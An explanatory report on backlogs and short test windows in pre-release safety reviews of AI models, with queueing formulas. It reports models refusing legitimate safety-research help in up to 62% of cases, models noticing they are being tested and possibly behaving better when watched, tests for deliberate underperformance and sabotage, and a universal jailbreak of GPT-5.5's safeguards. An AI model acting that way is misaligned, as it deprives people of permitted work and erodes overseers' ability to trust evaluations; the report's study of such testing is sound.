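# Reducing backlogs in safety evaluation and audit of AI models before release

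## Who reviews an AI model before release, and what counts as a backlog

In a pre-release review, reviewers test a new AI model and check its developer's safety claims before the developer puts the model into use. They look mainly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to block such help. A reviewer may be a team inside the company, a government institute or an independent organisation. There are few reviewers for the number of models. A backlog is the set of models that developers have submitted for review but reviewers have not yet started or finished reviewing.

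In a patent office, the number of applications waiting for review would show how bad its shortage of review capacity is. For AI models, the number waiting can be zero even when most models get no proper review, because a developer can often release a model without waiting. Whether the developer has to wait depends on who the reviewers are and what they can demand.

### From training to release

While training a model, a company saves copies of it, called checkpoints. Reviewers may have to start on a checkpoint from before the end of training. If the company gives them one on 1 March and releases a later one on 1 April, their findings describe the March version, and somebody has to judge whether they also apply to the April version.

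The company's own staff test the model first, mostly through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards hold. One common evaluation of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model uses software tools to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, uses this format widely, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025. A program can score the result, so such tests are easy to repeat. Other evaluations need people. Experts probe a model and its safeguards by hand, and researchers run human uplift studies to measure whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

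Then, or at the same time, the company gives outside reviewers access to the model. The test window is the time between the date a reviewer gets access and the date its findings are due. A reviewer that gets access on 3 March and has findings due on 17 March has a 14-day window, regardless of how much work it can do in that time.

In the United States, the government reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In autumn 2026 its name changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop uses in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The new name fits an executive order of 29 September under which agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

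CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. When it announced the last three agreements, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what a model is able to do, which may be much more than it will do for an ordinary user.

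UK AISI also tests models before and after release. It has focused on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Its tests cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards.

METR, an independent organisation, evaluates what models can do without a person guiding each step. It lists 15 model reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three, on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, had no company involvement. Only two of the 15 date from 2026, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though METR spent part of that year reviewing developers' risk assessments instead. Apollo Research, also independent, looks for deception, especially models that hide what they are doing from the people in charge of them. SecureBio tests models for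 knowledge that could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen.

Unlike an evaluator, an auditor checks a developer's claims, procedures and records against a stated standard, and may never run the model. For instance, an auditor might compare the record of who approved a release with the company's written rules on who must approve one. Six companies took on something like this when they signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies could therefore hire the auditor a month before the standards it is to check against are in place.

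The company decides whether to release the model, and none of the outside reviewers above has a general legal power to stop it. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio need the developer's consent for any access before release, and the big companies can limit that access or do without the evaluations, as the Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI works through agreements. No British statute entitles the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to see a model, and the institute has described the science as too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

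### Three ways to tie a review to a release

The effect of a reviewer shortage depends on how release is tied to review. With a gate, the company has a rule or practice of not releasing a model until the review is finished. For example, nobody may switch on public access before the biosecurity team has signed off. With a fixed window, reviewers get a set number of days and report what they have found by then, and the model goes out. With release regardless, the company keeps to its own date whether or not anyone has reviewed the model.

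An invented case shows how far apart the results can lie. One review team needs four weeks for a full review, and a new model arrives every two weeks, 26 in a year. The team can do 13 full reviews in that time, half of what it would need to do. The last column of the table gives coverage, the share of models put into use that had a full review first. (A company that releases ten models, seven of them after a full review, has coverage of 70%.)

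| Arrangement | Models released in the year | Review each model got | Models waiting at year's end | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 13 | Full | 13 | 100% |
| Fixed window of two weeks | 26 | Half the work of a full review | 0 | 0% |
| Release regardless | 26 | Full for 13, none for 13 | 0 | 50% |

The shortage is the same in every row, but only the gate makes models wait. Under the gate, a model submitted at the end of the year would wait another 52 weeks for its review to start. With a fixed window, the same shortage makes reviews shallow, and if models are released regardless, some reviews never happen. Nobody waits in either of those cases, so a report of "no backlog" means little unless the reader knows which arrangement is in use.

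Coverage also has a weakness, because it depends on what counts as a full review. If the team in the example relabelled its two-week reviews as full, coverage under the fixed window would rise from 0% to 100% with no change in the work.

Developers can combine the arrangements, with a gate for their own staff's tests and a fixed window for outsiders. The AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, called rigorous evaluation on tight timelines a key challenge, particularly before release. It estimated that automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, while the deepest assessments, with full expert probing and sometimes human uplift studies, could take several weeks. A two-week window is long enough for the automated tests but probably not for the deepest assessments.

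### The US executive order of June 2026

The best-known attempt to set a review period is the US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls stopped an earlier draft that he was due to sign on 21 May. According to a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some in the industry had pushed for 14, and the signed order allows 30.

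Under section 3 of the order, federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models pass the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the developer and the government together choose partners for early access. Under a closing clause, none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

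The order's 30-day window is a maximum, so a developer that offers five days still complies. The window ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and the order sets no length for the stage between that and public release. It does not require the government to finish its tests within the window, and it sets no consequence if the tests go badly. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

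As written, this is a fixed window that developers may decline. The law firm Jones Walker finds that it resembles oversight but lacks "the ability to say no". The firm also takes the cut from 90 days to 30 as a sign that objectors saw the window as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. That may be why they objected, but by the UK AISI durations quoted above, 30 days would allow a standard review and perhaps a deep one. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, raises the harder problem that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it. Fixes take time even when they agree, and it is unclear who has the final say on release.

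The administration's actions that same month did not fit the text well. It ordered the shutdown of Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was already public, under undisclosed criteria, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of federally vetted entities. OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

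Critics concluded that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as preapproval in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar argument. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* disagrees and reads participation as optional. Cooley's reading looks legally correct, and Just Security, a legal journal, adds that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme because it would need a statutory basis that the order does not invoke. But OpenAI complied even though no court had ruled. The two cases also differ more than the critics suggest. Fable 5 was recalled after release. Only GPT-5.6 resembles preapproval, and there the government narrowed the release but did not forbid it. The American system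 is probably best described as voluntary on paper, with the administration occasionally using pressure to impose preapproval in individual cases.

### The framework finalised in August

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, and they appear to have met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry would follow the next day, but gave no details of its contents. The White House also would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

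On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor a developer has to publish results or say whether the developer took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company submitted its Astra model. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was not known which models it covers or whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose access to American models before release, which would eliminate a second set of tests. No report of publication had appeared by 4 December 2026.

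A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objected to the secrecy because most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training passes the threshold. Outsiders have neither the threshold nor a record of participation, so they cannot count the models that ought to enter the American queue or those that did. CAISI could have provided some of this information, but the Associated Press reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

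Where there is a shortage, reviewers can complete each review faster. Governments, developers and independent organisations can also add people, computing power or access to models. A third option is for developers to send fewer models to full review, which is sensible if the models left out carry little risk but otherwise lets developers avoid scrutiny.

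## How long reviewers get, and what is left undone

Outside reviewers have usually had between three working days and three weeks to test a new model before its release. Developers sometimes publish how long reviewers had in the system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Reviewers sometimes publish this in their own reports. Neither is required to disclose it, and for many models neither has done so.

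### The published test windows

For three models, the reviewers or developers have published how long the review lasted. METR published a dated log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic printed UK AISI's account of its time with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio and OpenAI gave the dates for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the kinds of access it received but gave no dates.

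Most of the other figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the blogger miclchen collected testing times published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on the list, did the research. The blogger spot-checked it and advised readers to verify the figures in the original documents. The weekday counts are calculated and ignore public holidays.

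| Model and release | Reviewer | Published length | What it measures | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access | 5 | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access | 5 | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Testing | 5 | miclchen, quoting METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Testing | 11 to 15 | miclchen, quoting the system card and METR |
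| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Testing | About 15 | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Access | 5 at most | miclchen, quoting the system card and a later paper |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Testing | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing | 6 | miclchen, quoting the system card |
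| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Access | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing | 3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Access | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Access | 6 | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | | | METR |

The table gives no review length for any model released after April 2026. Some of the system cards from June to November may well give one, so the gap is not evidence that developers have stopped disclosing review lengths. Outside testing continued. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

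UK AISI may have had no testing window for some models that autumn. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A list of published testing windows omits such cases, because a reviewer that never gets access has no window to report.

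### Twenty business days as a standard

Two documents from 2025 give guidance on how long reviewers should get. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", in the wording miclchen quotes. Under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" when reviewers assess "substantially novel systems".

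No review in the table lasted the standard 20 business days, or four calendar weeks. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until the day before release, it had some version of the model for 20 weekdays, but its evaluation took only about three weeks. UK AISI's three working days on Opus 4.6 were 15% of the standard.

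The two texts would treat minor updates differently. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, so OpenAI could defend allowing nine weekdays under AEF-1, which asks for the full period only when a system is substantially novel. That would be harder to defend under the EU Code, which makes no such distinction in the quoted sentence. Both texts leave room for exceptions through words like "most" and "often", so a developer that allows a week can claim that its model is one. The US executive order allows at most 30 days, or about 21 weekdays, which is close to the EU Code's minimum.

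Whether windows are getting shorter is less clear. METR's window grew from six days for o1-preview in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, then fell to two weeks for the smaller update. UK AISI's testing time fell from about six weekdays for Opus 4.5 to three for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute may have chosen a narrower task the second time.

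Some testers say they have far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. Their complaint deserves weight because they know about arrangements that never appear in a system card. But Axios does not say how many testers reported this or which models they meant.

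Because testers need the companies' consent, they "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. A tester that demands four weeks may get no access next time. Chan attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

Reviewers also get little time because developers finish their models late. OpenAI told METR which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final just three days before METR submitted its draft findings. If the release date is fixed, a company can give reviewers longer with the final model only by finishing it sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has argued that outside testing should happen during training instead, because a model with harmful aims could do damage inside the company before its release.

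### How much work fits into a window

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little of a review window may go into testing the released model. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 10 November OpenAI answered the most critical parts of METR's questionnaire about the model and the company's use of it. On 11 November OpenAI said that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

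Except in passages about the early checkpoint, the published report gives only results obtained after the bug warning. If the preliminary report did the same, METR collected its main results in two or three days, although it describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks.

METR still reached a clear conclusion because it had evaluated GPT-5 three months earlier and could ask the narrower question of whether the new model differed greatly from GPT-5. Some side checks were limited. METR examined only 81 transcripts in which it could see the model's reasoning, and it did not complete a like-for-like comparison of the software set-ups for running the model. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire without verifying them.

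Access time and working time also differed in SecureBio's review of GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access for eight days, during which three specialists with doctorates spent a combined total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two checkpoints. That is less than three full days of work for one person. SecureBio also ran a large set of automated tests, but the conversations were the part that needed scarce experts.

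Limits on use reduce how much testing a day of access allows. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach a usage cap. They then cannot run large evaluations in the time they have.

METR's figures give an idea of what such a cap would do. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a task, but found that tokens beyond the first five million helped only a little. At five million tokens each, the 385 attempts it screened for cheating would use about 1.9 billion. If the connection allowed one million tokens a minute, a figure invented for this example, a tester with sole use of it would need 32 hours to run all the attempts. If five testers shared it equally, each would need almost a week, which is as long as many of the windows in the table.

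Too little computing power can also make a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt in simulated network attacks, and the model's performance was still improving near that limit. OpenAI reports that UK AISI believes a higher limit would have produced better scores.

In other cases, more days of access would not help because the right test does not exist yet. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. He said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

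For these reasons, the lengths in the table are only a rough guide to how much reviewing took place. They also mix different measures. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days, while UK AISI spent three working days testing Opus 4.6. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks for what appears to be the same work.

The published windows are probably not a fair sample either, since miclchen could include only models for which someone had stated a length. It is unclear whether companies disclose only their longest windows, as one would expect, because several of the published ones are very short. Reviewers are not always free to publish the missing lengths themselves. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and says it changed none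 of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI removed any dates.

### Reviews that ended without an answer

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 produced no finding. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, meaning flagrant cases of the model working against its developers' intentions. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so Apollo could learn little from its good behaviour.

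Apollo decided that it could not learn much more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a joint summary that Anthropic printed in the system card, Apollo asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Lack of time was only part of the cause. Apollo met the same difficulty with GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 but still delivered an assessment. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 showed at least moderate awareness of being in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, and in 52% in one test of whether it would deliberately underperform. Apollo said this complicated its results, but concluded that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than with earlier models. Opus 4.6 may have been a worse case, since Apollo gave no percentage for it. A few extra days would probably have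 made no difference, because Apollo needed time to invent new tests. If the release had depended on Apollo's findings, Anthropic would have had to wait for those tests. Instead, it released the model 12 days after Apollo first got access.

UK AISI got further with the same model in three working days, probably because it already had tests that it had used on earlier Claude models. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. The institute acknowledged that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not looked at any route to harm other than sabotage of safety research. A model might also commit sabotage so rarely that a short test would miss it.

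OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without UK AISI having verified that the final safeguards worked. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The institute's experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem that prevented verification.

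Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI had also commissioned separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the safeguards, and it reports that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak verified in those campaigns. But OpenAI is the only source for that result. UK AISI, which had already broken an earlier version of the safeguards, would have been a more independent check.

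In its account, OpenAI does not attribute this failure to a shortage of reviewers or time. UK AISI had the staff and had already found the jailbreak. With a correctly configured version, it could probably have retried the known attack within a day or two, though searching for new attacks would have taken longer. OpenAI could have closed much of the gap by delaying the release until that retest, which would not have required more reviewers.

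SecureBio did not systematically test whether GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would withstand jailbreaks, and it cited that uncertainty as one reason it still saw a serious biosecurity concern. In one set of tests, the model refused so many tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining tasks. The checkpoints it tested also differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to run its evaluations again after release.

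### Releases that waited on the US government

In June 2026 the US government held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and caused Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The evidence points to political decisions in both cases, so they are probably not examples of a backlog in government testing.

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI began the limited preview, so METR was not holding up the wider release. CAISI does not seem to have been the obstacle either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as only peripherally involved when the administration delayed the model and later approved it.

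OpenAI used the delay to continue testing its safeguards during the preview. This followed what it called more intensive safeguard testing than for any earlier release, which included an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. By the general release, OpenAI was describing the whole period as its most extensive evaluation yet. The extra work may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but Transformer's account gives no indication that the government was waiting for the results.

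The Anthropic case is clearer because Fable 5 was already public and selected customers had Mythos 5. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, Anthropic withdrew both because of US export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on what it could do, but the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

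Transformer relies partly on press reports and unnamed sources, so its account of who wanted what is uncertain. The order of events is better established, and a testing backlog cannot explain it. More staff at CAISI would probably not have shortened either delay.

### Late releases in Europe

GovAI, a research institute, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to see which reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never. It found that 11% were late or missing in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU.

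Of the 68 cases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation. The 68 seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Nine others had causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

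GovAI's summary does not list waiting for a safety reviewer among the causes of late European releases, so a late release there is weak evidence of a testing backlog. But the study could easily have missed a backlog. It measures delay against the American release date, so a model that a review delayed equally everywhere would count as on time. GovAI also used public sources, and a company may not say publicly why a model is late.

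### No published count of waiting models

No government, developer or independent reviewer appears to have published a count of models waiting for review. In November 2026 the US administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It declined despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. METR's public list covers only evaluations for which it has issued a report, so outsiders cannot use it to tell how many requests METR turned down or postponed.

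## Measuring a backlog and finding its cause

Any reviewer could use its own records to count the models awaiting review. With a few dates for each model, it could also tell whether more staff would shorten the wait or whether most of the time is spent on contracts, access and fixes.

### Eight dates for each model

A review passes back and forth between the developer and the reviewer, so its total length does not show which of them caused the delay. Recording eight dates shows how much of the time each of them took: the developer's request, the contract, working access to the model, the first test, the findings, the fix, the retest and the sign-off.

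A hypothetical team needs an average of 10 days of work per review and receives 0.09 models a day, or about 33 a year. The table shows one typical model's record in calendar days.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to contract | 5 to 19 January | 14 | Both sides |
| Contract to working access | 19 to 26 January | 7 | Developer |
| Access to first test | 26 January to 19 April | 83 | Reviewer, busy with other models |
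| First test to findings | 19 to 28 April | 9 | Reviewer, at work on this model |
| Findings to fix | 28 April to 19 May | 21 | Developer |
| Fix to retest | 19 to 26 May | 7 | Reviewer, busy with other models |
| Retest to sign-off | 26 to 27 May | 1 | Reviewer, at work on this model |

The whole process took 142 days. The model was in the queue for 90 days until the team was free, and the team worked on it for 10. The developer took 28 days to provide access and fix the problems, and the two sides took 14 days to agree a contract. More reviewers could have saved up to 90 days, while a developer that worked twice as fast would have saved only 14. If the developer had taken six months over the fix, most of the delay would have remained however many reviewers there were.

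The dates need rules so that delays are attributed to the right party. Access should count from the day the model works as agreed. Otherwise the time lost to a faulty version, such as the one UK AISI got of GPT-5.5's safeguards, would count as the reviewer's delay. The request date matters because some reviewers may sign contracts only when they have a free team, so developers wait before the contract instead of after it. For the same reason, reviewers should log the requests that they refuse and those that developers withdraw. They should also log the days they work on each model, because a reviewer could make its waiting time look short by running one trivial test on the first day.

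In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) recommend a similar record for workplaces where people check AI-written work, such as code or legal files. It would include timestamps, the reviewer's effort, any errors, and links from each finished task to later work to correct it.

### Little's law

A simple formula connects the size of a backlog to the time that models spend in it:

L = λW

L is the average number of models on the reviewer's side of the process, whether waiting or under review. The inflow is λ (lambda), and W is the average time a model spends on the reviewer's side. The invented team receives 0.09 models a day and each spends 100 days on the team's side, so the backlog averages nine models, with about eight waiting and one under review.

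The formula is named after John Little, an operations researcher who published a proof in 1961. In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) explains that it holds because an item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. Suppose that 90 models pass through the team in 1,000 days and spend a total of 9,000 days there. Dividing 9,000 by the 1,000 days gives an average of nine models present at any time, and dividing it by the 90 models gives an average of 100 days each.

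Little and Graves (2008) stress in *Little's Law* that the formula makes few assumptions. It holds for any number of review teams, any order of service and any pattern of review lengths, provided that conditions stay steady over a long period. Its main use is to find one of the three quantities from the other two. For example, an outsider who knew only that a reviewer received 33 models a year and usually had nine on hand could work out that a review took about 100 days.

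The formula also works for each stage separately. If the model in the table is typical, about 2.5 models (0.09 × 28) are with developers at any time, and another 1.3 are waiting for a contract. A reviewer that counted every open file would therefore report about 13 models, though it was delaying only nine of them. Two reviewers with the same workload could publish very different backlogs if only one counted models that developers were fixing.

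Over a short period, the averages can mislead. Little and Graves warn of "end effects", which arise because some models began waiting before the period started and others are still waiting when it ends. The second group is the larger problem when judging a reviewer's performance. A model that has waited 300 days and still has no reviewer is left out of the average for finished reviews, so the average can look good while the oldest cases get older. A reviewer can avoid this by also publishing how many models are still waiting and how long each has waited.

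### Utilisation and waiting time

Utilisation, the share of review capacity in use, explains most of why a 10-day review takes 100 days, which Little's law does not explain. Utilisation is inflow multiplied by service time and divided by the number of teams. For the invented team it is 0.09 × 10 ÷ 1 = 0.9, so models wait for months even though the team is free one day in ten.

For a single team, the standard formula for the average time in the system is:

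W = 1/(μ − λ)

μ (mu) is the number of reviews the team could finish per day if it always had a model to work on. At 10 days per review, μ is 0.1. The difference between 0.1 and 0.09 is 0.01, and 1 divided by 0.01 is 100 days.

The formula assumes that the team reviews one model at a time, that no model leaves before its review is finished, and that inflow stays below capacity. It also assumes that submissions arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate, and that review lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are short and a few are very long. Real reviews will not fit all of these assumptions. For example, developers may submit models in bunches, and a deadline may cut a long review short. The formula is better for showing roughly how a queue responds to a change than for predicting the date of a particular review.

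The next table keeps the 10-day average and changes only the number of submissions.

| Models submitted per day | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 days | 1 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 50 days | 4 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 100 days | 9 |
| 0.095 | 0.95 | 200 days | 19 |
| 0.099 | 0.99 | 1,000 days | 99 |

A 10% rise in submissions, from 0.09 to 0.099 a day, makes the time in the system ten times as long, because the team cannot save idle time from quiet days for later. When a review overruns by 10 days, the team has to catch up in its spare time. At a utilisation of 0.9 it has one spare day in ten, so catching up takes about 100 days, compared with 20 at a utilisation of 0.5.

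At a utilisation of 1 or more there is no stable average at all, and under a gate the queue never stops growing.

When a team is close to full capacity, a small error in its records can greatly distort the estimated wait. The invented team's 10 days per model include one day of retesting. If the 10-day figure had left out that day and each model really took 11 days, utilisation would be 0.99 and the formula would give a time in the system of 1,100 days. A manager who believed the 10-day figure could not explain the long wait.

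A team's overall utilisation can also hide a shortage of one kind of specialist. Suppose a team has ten people but only one biologist, who must spend 10 days on every review. The biologist's utilisation can be 0.9 while the other nine are idle half the time, and hiring an eleventh person who is not a biologist will not shorten the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo's model therefore defines capacity as the time of the scarcest reviewers rather than total staff.

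The average is also a poor guide to what a single developer should expect. Virtamo derives the distribution of time in the system under the single-team assumptions in *Queueing Theory*. If the invented team takes models in order of arrival, half of them finish within about 69 days, but one in ten takes more than 230 days and one in twenty takes about 300 or more. A developer that must set a release date months ahead would probably care more about these slow cases than about the average.

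### How uneven reviews lengthen the wait

Two teams with the same utilisation can have very different queues, because waiting also depends on how much review lengths and the gaps between submissions vary. Kingman's approximation, which the British mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, includes both:

Q ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (A + S)/2 × τ

Q is the average wait before a review begins, ρ (rho) is utilisation and τ (tau) is the average service time. A measures how much the gaps between submissions vary, and S measures how much review lengths vary. Both are the variance divided by the square of the average, so 0 means perfect regularity and 1 matches the random pattern in the single-team formula.

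For the invented team, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 9 and both A and S are 1. The wait is 9 × 1 × 10 = 90 days, and the review itself brings the total to 100, as before. If every review took exactly 10 days, S would be 0, and the same team doing the same amount of work would have a wait of 45 days and a total of 55.

Uneven review times increase the time a model spends in the system. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 5 days and the tenth takes 55. The average is still 10 days, but S rises to 2.25 and the time in the system rises to about 156 days. If submissions were bunched instead, raising A to 3, a model would spend about 190 days in the system.

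Kingman's approximation assumes a single team, steady long-run averages and a utilisation below 1. It also treats the gaps between submissions and the review lengths as independent of each other. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, it becomes exact as utilisation approaches 1 and is reasonably accurate at moderate levels. When submissions arrive at random, it gives the same answer as the exact Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, so the figures of 55 and 156 days are exact under the stated assumptions. The 190-day figure for bunched submissions is approximate.

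Bartolucci and Vivo use the exact formula to show that a queue can get longer even when the average task gets shorter. In one of their examples, AI help reduces the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but some errors escape the first check and return as long corrections. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI help and 42 minutes with it. The time saved outweighs the effect of more uneven task lengths only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. These numbers come from a theoretical model, not a real office, but they give a reason to be careful with shortcuts in safety reviews. A shortcut that saves a day on most models may lengthen the queue if it occasionally leads to a long second review.

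### Comparing four changes

Readers can use the formulas to compare remedies before spending money on them. Each row below changes only one thing about the invented team.

| Change | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 100 days | 9 |
| Reviews 10% shorter | 0.81 | 47 days | 4.3 |
| 10% fewer submissions | 0.81 | 53 days | 4.3 |
| All reviews the same length | 0.9 | 55 days | 5 |
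| A second team | 0.45 | 12.5 days | 1.1 |

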